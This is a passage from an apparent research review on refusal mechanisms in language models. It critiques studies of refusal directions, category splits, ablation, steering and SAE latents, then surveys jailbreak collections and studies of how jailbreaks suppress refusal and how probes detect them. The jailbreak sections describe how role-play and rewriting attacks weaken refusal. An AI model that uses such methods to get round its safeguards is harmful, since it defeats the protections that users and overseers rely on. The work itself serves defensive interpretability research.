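Even if refusal depends on harm, harm may be only part of what the model represents about right and wrong. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson studied whether refusal draws on that broader moral content in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

It uses two kinds of prompts. The first contrasts morally loaded text with neutral text, drawn from short stories about actions, fables and everyday moral judgements. These contrasts give a set of directions for moral content. The second consists of matched harmful and harmless requests, called twins. One illustrative pair is a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help handling those funds honestly.

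Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between twins but limited the change to the first k moral directions. If x and y are the activations on the two requests, and Pₖ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions, the patched activation is

x + Pₖ(y − x).

The outcome is the share of the full patch's effect that this limited patch reproduces. The study measures it for movement along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement. On 42 pairs in OLMo-3, the shares were:

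| Moral directions included | Refusal | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **3** | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| **8** | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| **16** | 0.24 | 0.66 |

A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Adding more moral directions increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal, which suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and little on other moral content.

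The evidence for this difference is still thin. Only 19 of 48 newly written pairs passed the screening test, which brought the total to 42 with the 23 from the first run. The study's confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for the question because it refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in a separate set graded by severity. The main result therefore concerns movement along an internal direction more than actual refusals.

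The other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1, patching the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of that on judgement, while patching harm alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in that model seems to use broad moral content. Consistent with this, removing its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 percent.

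For Qwen2.5, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal, and harm alone reproduced 38%. Nineteen pairs were too few to determine whether refusal used as much moral content as judgement did. GPT-OSS looked closer to the harm-based pattern, but that result is based only on similarities between directions, without the patching test.

Some of the contrast between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 comes from the choice of layer. The OLMo-3 figures in the table are from layer 16. The gap was much smaller at layer 12, where its shares were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The models also differ greatly in how often they refuse. Llama-3.1 refused nine of ten requests in a baseline test of harmful intent.

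The twins don't separate harm from alarming words. Like the earlier pair about allergies, the illustrative twins mark intent with particular words, such as "embezzle" and "honestly", and the harm direction may partly represent those words. Rewriting each pair as a group of four, as in the email example, would show how much of the 0.33 depends on harm itself.

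## Prompts sorted by category: eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse impossible or incomplete requests as well as harmful ones, which range from hate speech to unlicensed legal advice. Researchers who sort prompts by category can repeat the same measurement for each kind of refusal and check whether the results agree.

In a February 2026 paper, later revised, Joad and colleagues used eleven sets of prompts, or splits, to study instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Each split pairs prompts that call for refusal with harmless prompts, and they computed each direction from 32 prompts of each kind.

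| Source | Prompts that call for refusal (number left after filtering) |
|---|---|
| **WildGuardMix** | General safety (128) |
| **CoCoNot** | Safety (128), humanizing (66), incomplete (55), indeterminate (59), unsupported (91) |
| **SORRY-Bench** | Crime (128), hate speech (47), inappropriate topics (116), unqualified advice (48) |
| **XSTest** | "Over-refusal" (128) |

Humanizing requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past. Unsupported requests ask for something outside the model's abilities, such as transcribing a recording. Incomplete and indeterminate requests are too vague or ambiguous to answer.

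The name of the XSTest split is misleading. Joad and colleagues describe it as covering harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, but according to their appendix, the prompts that call for refusal are XSTest's unsafe ones. Its direction is therefore another contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. In a separate test, they computed a direction from refused and answered harmless prompts. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10, although repeated estimates of it agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.77. A split built from wrongly refused harmless prompts might have given a direction unlike any of the others in the study.

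### What a shared harmless pool does

CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench, as used here, have no harmless prompts of their own. Joad and colleagues therefore took the harmless side for both from WildGuardMix, which has 430 suitable prompts. If a and a′ are the mean activations for two categories and b is the harmless mean, then

(a − b) − (a′ − b) = a − a′.

The harmless mean drops out of this difference, but it still affects the cosine between the two directions.

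Suppose every direction is the sum of a part g that all categories share and a part u of its own, with all these parts at right angles and every u the same length. The cosine between any two directions is then

|g|² / (|g|² + |u|²).

Using the same harmless pool for every category makes comparisons fair, but it can also make the categories look more similar to each other. If g and u both have length 1, the cosine is 0.50. If the harmless pool has an unusual style that adds a component of length 2 to g, at right angles to the rest, the cosine rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although the categories are no more alike than before.

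The XSTest split's direction has the two lowest cosines in the study, −0.06 with the incomplete split's direction and 0.10 with the unsupported split's. This may be because the XSTest split uses XSTest's own safe prompts, which are designed to sound alarming.

### The cosines and their noise floor

Joad and colleagues call cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 typical on Gemma. Of the 55 pairs of categories in their published matrix, 18 fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The median is 0.57.

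To measure how much of this could come from sampling noise, the team repeatedly drew new samples of 32 and 32 from one category and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every category, and 0.96 for CoCoNot as a whole. If the directions for two categories differ by more than resampled directions from one category do, sampling noise is unlikely to be the reason.

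The floor is somewhat too favourable for the small categories. The hate-speech pool has 47 prompts, so two samples of 32 must share at least 17 and will share about 22 on average. Shared prompts bring the same noise into both estimates, which makes them agree too well. If ρ is the cosine that separate samples would give and f is the fraction of prompts in common, the observed cosine is roughly

ρ + f(1 − ρ).

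For hate speech, f is about 0.68 and the observed cosine is 0.989, so ρ is about 0.97. The pools for unqualified advice, incomplete requests and indeterminate requests also have fewer than 64 prompts, and the same correction lowers their cosines to between 0.93 and 0.96. The correction ignores noise from the harmless side, where samples overlap much less, so it probably overcorrects. Joad and colleagues also compared non-overlapping samples, though only from a pool of all categories, and got a cosine of 0.92.

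Overlap therefore inflates the noise floor, but it doesn't support the idea that the categories share one direction, because sampling error can't turn 0.95 into 0.5. Resamples from one collection also have similar wording, so a high floor doesn't rule out an effect of the source.

### Category or source?

Two splits, one from CoCoNot and one from WildGuardMix, cover harmful requests in general, but their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.66. Hate speech and crime are different categories, but both splits come from SORRY-Bench, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92. In this comparison, the source of the prompts seems to affect the direction more than the category does.

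The other cosines show how this could happen. CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for CoCoNot's four non-safety categories, while WildGuardMix's safety direction averages only 0.24 with the same four. Yet both safety splits should be about equally far from requests that are merely vague or impossible.

The shared harmless pool may explain this. In the WildGuardMix split, the harmful and harmless prompts come from the same collection, so its general style cancels out of the difference between them. In every CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench split, the difference also includes whatever distinguishes that collection from WildGuardMix. XSTest, where both sides share a source, has an average of 0.12 with the four non-safety categories, while the averages for the SORRY-Bench splits range from 0.43 to 0.56. All five safety and content splits with mismatched sources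 are closer to the non-safety categories than the two with matched sources are. A source effect would produce this pattern, but two matched splits are too few to establish one.

Category clearly matters as well. Joad and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and got two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for CoCoNot's four non-safety categories. They point out that CoCoNot's safety split falls in the first cluster. Its direction has an average cosine of 0.85 with those of the four SORRY-Bench splits and 0.64 with those of CoCoNot's other categories. So source alone doesn't determine the clusters, but this result doesn't show how much of any particular cosine comes from the source.

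To separate the influence of category from that of source, researchers would have to vary both. They could take hate-speech, crime and harmless prompts from each of two collections and compute four directions, each contrasting one harmful category with harmless prompts from the same collection. If category matters more, the two hate-speech directions should be more alike than the hate-speech and crime directions from one collection; if source matters more, the reverse should hold. For a simpler check, researchers can use harmless prompts alone to find a direction for source, by taking the difference between the two collections' harmless means, and then measure how far each category's direction points along it.

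Researchers can also hold the source constant by writing all the prompts themselves. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat posted on the forum LessWrong, one team wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each of five kinds of harm. The cosines between the directions for different kinds of harm still ranged from 0.32 (weapons and privacy breaches) to 0.79 (self-harm and fraud). But the team used different harmless prompts for each kind of harm and chose the best layer for each direction separately, and either choice could have lowered the cosines.

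### Does topic explain the directions?

In the revised paper, Joad and colleagues reply to the objection that their directions might reflect what the prompts are about. They had a language model label the subject of every prompt that called for refusal, without being given the prompt's split, and then merged the labels into 18 subjects. Politics and law appeared in all eleven splits, and technology and health in ten each. They conclude that subject alone can't explain the differences between the directions.

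This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that each category has its own topic. Topic could still be a confound, because a subject can appear in every split and be much more common in some than in others. A better test would be to reweight the prompts so that every split has the same mix of subjects, and the team already has the labels to do this.

A second appendix instead keeps the topic fixed and changes the type of refusal. A language model rewrote a split's 32 prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. The team rebuilt the direction from the new prompts and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. After safety prompts were rewritten as capability prompts, refusals that cited the model's own limits rose from 6 to 26. This is good evidence that the topic didn't determine the direction in that case.

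The other five rewrites had much less effect. The three towards safety raised the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance, and the two away from safety had no measurable effect. The baseline was also the unsteered model, whereas steering with the direction from the original prompts would have isolated the effect of the rewrite better.

The team gave the rewriting model examples from the target category, so the model may have copied the examples' phrasing as well as the type of request. So neither appendix separates category from source.

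### Steering raises refusal, but so would any strong push

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each of the eleven directions. They tested 200 prompts, 50 from each combination of harmful or harmless and refused or not refused. At the steering strength used for their main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. They compare steering to a single control knob.

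This leaves little room for the directions to differ. At about a third of the strength, Gemma refused 56 to 82 percent of the harmless prompts with the seven safety and content directions, but only 38 to 40 percent with the other four. The similarity is therefore partly a ceiling effect. It also has exceptions. On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests did not change the refusal rate, which stayed at about half.

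Without steering, Gemma refused half of the harmless prompts by construction, but with the weakest steering along any of the eleven directions, it refused only 20 to 29 percent. These figures contradict Joad and colleagues' description of both refusal rates as rising from one half. Until someone explains the drop, the curves at low strength are poor evidence that the eleven directions control refusal in the same way.

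The model's reason for refusing did differ between directions. When the team asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady and steered it along the humanizing direction, it replied that an AI has no ability to steal. With the incomplete direction, it replied that it didn't understand. A language model judged Gemma's refusals on 25 harmful prompts per direction, and found that all those under the humanizing and unsupported directions cited Gemma's own limits. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where even the humanizing direction produced more safety refusals than any other kind.

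### What remains after removing the safety direction

Removing a direction can separate categories that steering makes look alike. The team ablated one direction derived from safety prompts, then tested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had originally refused. These shares still led to refusal:

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanizing** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| **Incomplete** | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
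| **Indeterminate** | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| **Unsupported** | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| **Safety (CoCoNot)** | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| **General safety (WildGuardMix)** | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| **Four SORRY-Bench splits** | 0.00–0.06 | 0.02–0.11 | 0.00–0.11 |
| **XSTest** | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Joad and colleagues summarise the non-safety figures as roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and infer that these refusals involve something beyond the safety direction. That fits Gemma well, but the table has no proper baseline for the other models because the team reused prompts that Gemma had refused. Llama's 0.11 on incomplete requests could mean that ablation worked or that Llama would have answered most of them without ablation.

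Llama also kept refusing 43 percent of CoCoNot's safety requests, about the same share as in CoCoNot's non-safety categories. Llama's remaining refusals correlate with the collection a prompt came from at least as closely as with the prompt's category.

It is also unclear which prompts produced the safety direction. In a separate test on Gemma, removing the direction from the WildGuardMix split ended only 1.8 percent of refusals, and none of the eleven directions ended more than 14.1 percent. Removing a direction from another 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts ended 75.8 percent. Directions from resamples of WildGuardMix had an average cosine of 0.98, so two sets from that collection shouldn't behave so differently. The team chose the successful set using the collection's refusal labels instead of Gemma's replies, which may explain the difference. But the discrepancy makes it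 risky to treat the failure of a category's direction as evidence that the category has its own mechanism.

### One mechanism or several?

A single mechanism could explain why removing one safety direction ended more than half of Gemma's refusals even for requests unrelated to safety. The remaining refusals may not require a second mechanism. For example, if a user asks for a transcript of a recording but doesn't attach it, a model with no tendency to refuse would still lack the recording and should ask for it.

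The automatic judge may count such replies as refusals. Joad and colleagues checked it against three human annotators on XSTest and found that it matched them on 96.3 percent of the replies where they agreed with each other. The annotators disagreed on about 11 percent of replies, including ones that asked for more details or stated a limitation before offering partial help. Incomplete and unsupported requests tend to get these kinds of replies. Someone should read the replies still counted as refusals after ablation, and separate unwillingness from inability, before inferring a second mechanism.

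The case for several mechanisms rests on the same leftover refusals, the low cosines and the differences in wording, and other work also supports it. According to the summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as multi-dimensional "concept cones", which are whole regions of such directions. It also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention, so the cosines between categories can't settle whether their mechanisms are separate.

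Khindkar and Povarova tested whether different kinds of refusal can be separated by ablating SAE latents, again on Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as a request for its system prompt. Ablating 250 latents associated with harmful requests reduced refusal of those requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusal of questions about the model at 100 percent. Ablating 250 latents associated with questions about the model reduced refusal of those questions from 100 to 35 percent, while refusal of harmful requests stayed at 95 percent. Both results are hard to explain with a single shared mechanism.

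However, the second result is mostly a change in wording, since the tested model disclosed little more than before. When a language model judged the same replies, formal refusals of questions about the tested model fell from 65 to 40 percent and polite deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent.

Khindkar and Povarova's geometric evidence is weaker than it looks. The directions for the two categories had a cosine of 0.25, but each came from a classifier trained on only ten prompts per group. For harmful requests, the classifier's direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the plain difference in means on the same prompts. Since two methods agreed no better than that on identical data, 0.25 doesn't show a large difference between categories. Khindkar and Povarova also found that the two categories separate perfectly without the shared set of ordinary prompts. But a shared set tends to raise cosines,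 so it was unlikely to have caused the low one.

Their best experiment changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing but left its decision to refuse almost unchanged. Adding the harmful-request direction to ten questions about the model raised safety-related words from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens, while random directions of equal size gave 1.1 to 2.2. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but now cited harm. Some of the increase comes from stock phrases on the word list, such as "I cannot provide". The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

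Both readings could be right about different stages of processing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) searched for latents that control refusal in each of seven kinds of harm. Seven latents in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B were found for every category. Setting these shared latents to negative values made the models comply more often than doing the same to the latents specific to a category, even within that category. Suppressing the category-specific latents also reduced the shared latents' activity by about half, while suppressing random latents reduced it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. This suggests that separate detectors for different harms feed a common set of refusal latents.

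The search considered only latents close to the refusal direction, which favours latents shared across categories. All seven categories concerned harm, so it is still unknown whether vague or impossible requests activate the same latents.

Joad and colleagues report overlap across all eleven splits. For each split, they listed the 1,000 latents in Gemma that best separated refused from answered prompts, and at layer 20, 893 latents appeared on all eleven lists. Tied scores may account for much of this overlap. Khindkar and Povarova report that about 91 latents are active at a time in the autoencoder they used for this layer. If Joad and colleagues' autoencoder is similarly sparse, many of the 1,000 may never have been active on either refused or answered prompts, so they would all score zero. A program that breaks ties in a fixed order would then fill the rest of every list with the same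 irrelevant latents. Repeating the count with only the latents that score above zero would show whether this happened.

### How filtering unbalances the categories

A study that starts with balanced categories can lose that balance when it removes the prompts that the model answers. Suppose it starts with 100 requests about weapons and 100 for unlicensed financial advice, and the model refuses 95 of the weapons requests and 40 of the financial ones. After filtering, weapons requests make up 70 percent of the remaining prompts, and a direction computed from the pooled prompts mostly describes refusals about weapons.

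Yeo and colleagues filtered out whole categories of CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by subject. They kept the seven of its eleven categories that the model refused more than 80 percent of the time. They reasoned that the others were less informative about refusal because the models did not consistently treat them as harmful. This filter is sensible for finding a clear mechanism, but it means the latents were shown to be shared only among the categories that models refuse most reliably, and a separate mechanism is perhaps most likely where refusal is inconsistent. Even among the seven, intervening on the full set of latents worked worst for adult content and child abuse.

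Filtering prompt by prompt can do the same damage less visibly. A 2026 replication of the refusal-direction study, also posted on LessWrong, collected 550 harmful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 400 from SALAD-Bench (25 from each of 16 categories), 100 from AdvBench, and 50 written by Claude. The author dropped those that didn't produce a refusal, which left 297. Depending on how many of the other 150 prompts survived, SALAD-Bench lost between 103 and 253, so its categories kept an average of between 9 and 19 prompts each. The post doesn't break the losses down, so some categories may have almost disappeared.

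Joad and colleagues kept the categories the same size by drawing 32 prompts from each after filtering. The samples still lack the prompts that the model answered, which may be the least objectionable in their category.

A study should therefore report the refusal rate for each category before filtering and the number of prompts it kept. It can compute a direction for each category and average them with weights fixed in advance, either equal or based on real usage, so that refusal rates don't determine the weights. It should also repeat the main comparison without the filter. If the directions change much, the result applies only to the filtered prompts.

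### Choosing the categories beforehand

The collections in these studies divide requests at very different levels of detail, and not always by the same principle.

| Collection | Categories as used in these studies | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| **WildGuardMix** | 1 general harmful group | Whether the request is harmful |
| **CoCoNot** | 5 | Why the model should not simply comply |
| **CatQA** | 11 | Subject of the harm |
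| **SALAD-Bench** | 16 | Kind of harm |
| **SORRY-Bench** | 44, in 4 broad groups | Subject of the request |

The level of detail affects the cosines. Suppose the directions for any two narrow categories share a part of length 1, and each also has its own part of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Their cosine is 0.50. Averaging k narrow categories into a broad one reduces the squared length of the specific part to 1/k, so the broad directions look more alike. In Joad and colleagues' version of SORRY-Bench, hate speech combines 5 narrow categories and crime combines 19. Under these assumptions, their cosine would be

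1 / √((1 + 1/5)(1 + 1/19)) = 0.89,

which is close to the observed 0.92. Broad grouping could therefore explain the similarity as well as a shared source could. Cosines are easiest to compare between categories of similar breadth.

Fine categories avoid this averaging but need far more prompts. Using all 44 SORRY-Bench categories with 32 refused prompts each would require 1,408 refusals, but the study has only ten prompts per category before filtering. It would also mean comparing 946 pairs of categories, enough for some striking contrasts to appear by chance.

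The best level of detail for the categories depends on the claim being tested. Researchers can treat harm as a single category, with a fixed mix of subjects, if they are testing whether models refuse impossible requests by the same mechanism as harmful ones, because that test only needs categories based on the reason for refusal. But they need categories based on subject to test whether different harms have different detectors. The eleven splits mix both kinds of category, which makes it hard to tell whether a low cosine similarity reflects a difference in reason or in subject.

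Before computing any directions, researchers should write down the categories, the main comparisons and a rule for requests that fit two categories, such as a phishing email that involves both fraud and hacking. They should also set a minimum number of prompts per category and specify which categories to merge if too few prompts remain. With SORRY-Bench, for example, they could merge narrow categories into the broad group they belong to.

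Clusters found in the results can still be useful. Joad and colleagues' split between safety and ill-posed requests is plausible and largely matches the types of refusal they had defined beforehand. But they derived the clusters from Gemma's directions and used them to summarise how well ablation worked on Gemma. A stricter test would fix the two clusters and look for the same division in new prompts from other collections.

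## Prompts from red teams, jailbreak collections and chat logs

Prompts from red teams, jailbreak collections and chat logs were written by people who were trying to break a model or simply using one. They are closer to what a deployed model receives than prompts written for a benchmark, but each collection over-represents whatever its contributors happened to do.

### Where the prompts come from

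Benchmark writers usually start from a list of harms and write requests to match it. This guarantees some prompts about rare harms, but the requests tend to be short, explicit and uniform, as in AdvBench.

Red teams attack a model to find its failures. For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), paid workers talked with the company's models and tried to get harmful replies, mostly on subjects they chose themselves. Prompts collected this way over-represent attacks that a crowdworker can think of quickly, and can also over-represent popular methods. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51 percent of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction. A different family of attacks had the highest success rate, 17.2 percent, so how often an attack is used is a poor guide to how well it works.

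WildJailbreak (2024) takes its jailbreak tactics from users' chat logs, but language models combined those tactics with harmful requests, so most of the wording is synthetic. The collection also contains harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which let researchers separate the effect of jailbreak framing from the effect of harmful content.

Chat logs record ordinary use. WildChat (2024) comes from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) comes from a website where visitors could use and compare 25 models. ToxicChat (2023) contains labelled prompts from an online demo of the Vicuna model. All three over-represent people who seek out free research demos, some of whom come to test a model's limits.

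| Collection | Approximate size | Share harmful or toxic, by its own measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's red-team set** | 39,000 conversations | Nearly all are attempts to elicit harm |
| **WildJailbreak** | 262,000 prompts | About half |
| **ToxicChat** | 10,000 prompts | About 7% |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | 1 million conversations | About 5% |
| **WildChat** | 1 million conversations | About 10% of user messages |

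The last three shares aren't comparable. ToxicChat relies largely on human labels, LMSYS-Chat-1M uses one automatic moderation tool, and WildChat counts a message as toxic if either of two such tools flags it. Toxic text also includes insults and sexual content that a model doesn't need to refuse, so the share of requests that call for refusal may be much lower.

### Undoing one jailbreak with another's vector

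Jailbreak collections let researchers test whether different attacks defeat refusal in the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful prompts and tested four chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a vector, the mean activation on the jailbreak prompts minus the mean on the same requests without the jailbreak. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed successful jailbreaks, using 20 examples of each of 12 to 14 types.

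Every jailbreak vector reduced the success of jailbreak types other than its own. The success rate, which started at 100 percent by construction, fell to between 0 and 14 percent on average, depending on the vector and the model. With a random vector of the same length, it fell only to between 57 and 71 percent. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests also made the models comply far more often than adding a random vector did.

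Each average includes the vector's own jailbreak type, but excluding it would make little difference. The highest average is 13.85 percent over 13 types. Even if that vector had undone every jailbreak of its own type, its average over the other 12 would be only 15 percent.

It is less clear what the vectors have in common. Ball and colleagues report cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 and conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. But they compute every vector by subtracting the mean for the same kind of plain request, so anything that distinguishes jailbreaks in general from plain requests appears in all of them. Length may be one such difference, since a survey, *SoK* (2024), reports that jailbreak prompts are usually three times as long as common ones. Subtracting any of the vectors may simply move the activations back towards those of a plainly worded harmful request,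 which the model refuses.

Computing the vectors from harmless requests, with and without the same jailbreak formats, would help to test this. If these vectors undid harmful jailbreaks as well as the original vectors did, the shared component would concern the format.

The result is also limited to effective single-turn attacks on models from 2023 and early 2024. The team left out two encodings and all attacks that need several turns or a system prompt. They built vectors only for jailbreaks that often succeeded, which is reasonable because a failed jailbreak leaves little to undo.

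### Do jailbreaks hide the harm?

Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks might work by making a request look less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks were less similar to a harm direction at the end of the instruction. But the size of the drop in similarity didn't correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded, and the drop was much smaller in one model.

Ball and colleagues measured the drop at the tag that ends the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal more than by harm. Some of the drop could therefore reflect the model's readiness to comply. The drop was generally smaller when Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the instruction instead.

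Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks on five models in *JBShield* and reached a different conclusion. They found that jailbreak prompts still activate a component that represents harmful content, but that a second, jailbreak-related component overrides it. Their defence strengthens the first component and weakens the second, and they report that it cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent.

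Each component is the main direction of the differences between prompts paired at random from two groups. Random pairing doesn't hold topic or form constant, so the "toxic" component can reflect the wording of jailbreaks as well as harm. Finding it in both plain and jailbreak prompts is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognises harm than it appears.

The disagreement may come from the choice of attacks. *HARC* compared three attacks on the harm and refusal directions and found a different pattern for each. A role-play attack lowered the refusal reading and left the harm reading intact. An attack that automatically rewrites the request lowered harm and raised refusal, and one that presents the request as code lowered both. A study that used only one of these attacks could easily mistake its pattern for how jailbreaks work in general. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert testing a visual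 analysis tool also concluded that some attack families share a pathway while rewritten instructions take another, though this is one person's interpretation.

### Predicting success on an unseen attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's activations on a jailbreak prompt predict whether it will succeed. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful prompts and tested five models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. Counting the harmful prompts without an attack as a thirty-sixth condition would explain the difference.

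Applying every attack to every request is a good design because it separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the request. In a chat log, however, people may use one kind of attack mainly for one kind of request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also applies each of its 33 strategies to each of its 313 instructions, but it tests whether jailbreaks carry over between 20 models, not whether a mechanism carries over between attacks.

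Kirch and colleagues trained probes, classifiers that read activations, at the last token of the prompt. When the training and test prompts included the same attacks, the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed with over 80 percent accuracy in three models and at least 70 percent in the other two. The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack averaged under 70 percent in most cases and was often worse than guessing. Results were consistently better only for the Mistral model, which had no specific safety training.

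Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features, but a probe could also fail on a new attack because it had learned to recognise the attacks in its training data. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and another on 10 of 100. A probe that only identifies the attack and predicts its usual outcome is right 90 percent of the time, but it has no basis for predicting the outcome of a third attack. Balancing successes and failures within each attack, as well as overall, would remove this shortcut.

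Small sample sizes may also have contributed. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on 14 percent of prompts, or about 42 of 300. Adding an equal number of failures would give a test on that attack 84 prompts and a standard error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The other nine attacks had fewer successes.

These results conflict less directly with those of Ball and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Ball's vectors capture the difference between requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch's probes distinguish jailbreaks that succeed from jailbreaks that fail. Attacks could share a component that moves the model away from refusal and still differ in what makes them succeed on a particular request. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

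### Leaving out a whole collection

Later studies have mostly trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, then tested them on entire datasets left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, direct harmful requests and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one) was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training.

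Another classifier identified each prompt's source dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy. After Fomin merged two datasets, 11 of the 17 in the main test were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. This is only part of the explanation, since accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Standard corrections, such as reweighting the prompts, did not close the gap.

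A high score on an official test set can therefore be falsely reassuring. The probe reached 0.997 on held-out prompts, but these came from familiar datasets. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) has a similar limitation because its 100 test jailbreaks come from the same collection of user-written jailbreaks as its training set. It leaves other attack families to future work.

A failed transfer can also depend on how researchers read the model's activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested a probe on an unseen source in three models, and the AUC was 0.96 for a Qwen model, 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.74 for a Gemma model. They then appended an instruction asking the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. The Gemma AUC rose to 0.93. In their wider tests, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUC about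 as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

So the low figure for Gemma did not show that its representations of malicious prompts differ between sources in a way that prevents transfer. A similar change might have helped Kirch's probes, though predicting success is a different task. The differences between the three models are harder to interpret because David and Fomin ran Qwen in its thinking mode and Llama without a thinking mode.

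Averages can hide failures on particular collections, so results for each held-out collection are more useful than the mean. On Llama, an appended instruction that only told the model to read carefully changed the average AUC by less than half a point. But it raised AUC on two datasets and lowered it from 83 to 63 on a third, a collection of attempts to extract a password.

### A pooled set for reasoning models

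Combining benchmarks is another way to get varied prompts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, combined 520 prompts from AdvBench, 500 from the harder part of OR-Bench (a benchmark for over-refusal), 440 from SORRY-Bench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 200 from HarmBench. Removing 27 duplicates left 1,946 prompts.

One study tested whether a reasoning model's refusal is determined before it writes its chain of thought. For each prompt, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain, then scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the chain affects compliance, scores should vary less among replies from the same chain than among all replies to the prompt.

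This test needs prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused too much of the pooled set, so the team added 500 borderline prompts from OR-Bench for this experiment, bringing the total to 2,446. On the larger set, the average standard deviation of GPT-OSS-20B's scores was 0.045 across all replies to a prompt and 0.003 with the chain fixed. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the figures were 0.212 and 0.108.

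The reductions are good evidence that the chain of thought affects refusal, but their size depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.45 on contested prompts and zero on those the model always refuses or always answers. For the same model, the average standard deviation would be 0.045 on a set with 10 percent contested prompts and 0.09 on a set with 20 percent. The averages therefore can't be used to estimate how often the chain decides the outcome in real use.

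In a separate experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues split the original 1,946 prompts at random, using 75 percent to compute refusal directions and 25 percent for testing. In one version, they kept only prompts for which at least 80 percent of the replies clearly refused or at least 80 percent clearly complied. Ablating these directions increased compliance, but less reliably than in models without reasoning, and it damaged general ability.

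Comparing refused and answered prompts within one pool avoids the contrast with everyday instructions, but it may reintroduce a difference in source. If AdvBench supplies most of the refused prompts and OR-Bench most of the answered ones, the direction will partly separate the benchmarks. A table of outcomes by benchmark would show how serious this problem is. The random split also leaves near-duplicate AdvBench prompts on both sides of the split, so holding out one benchmark would be a stricter test.

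### Weighting by traffic or by category

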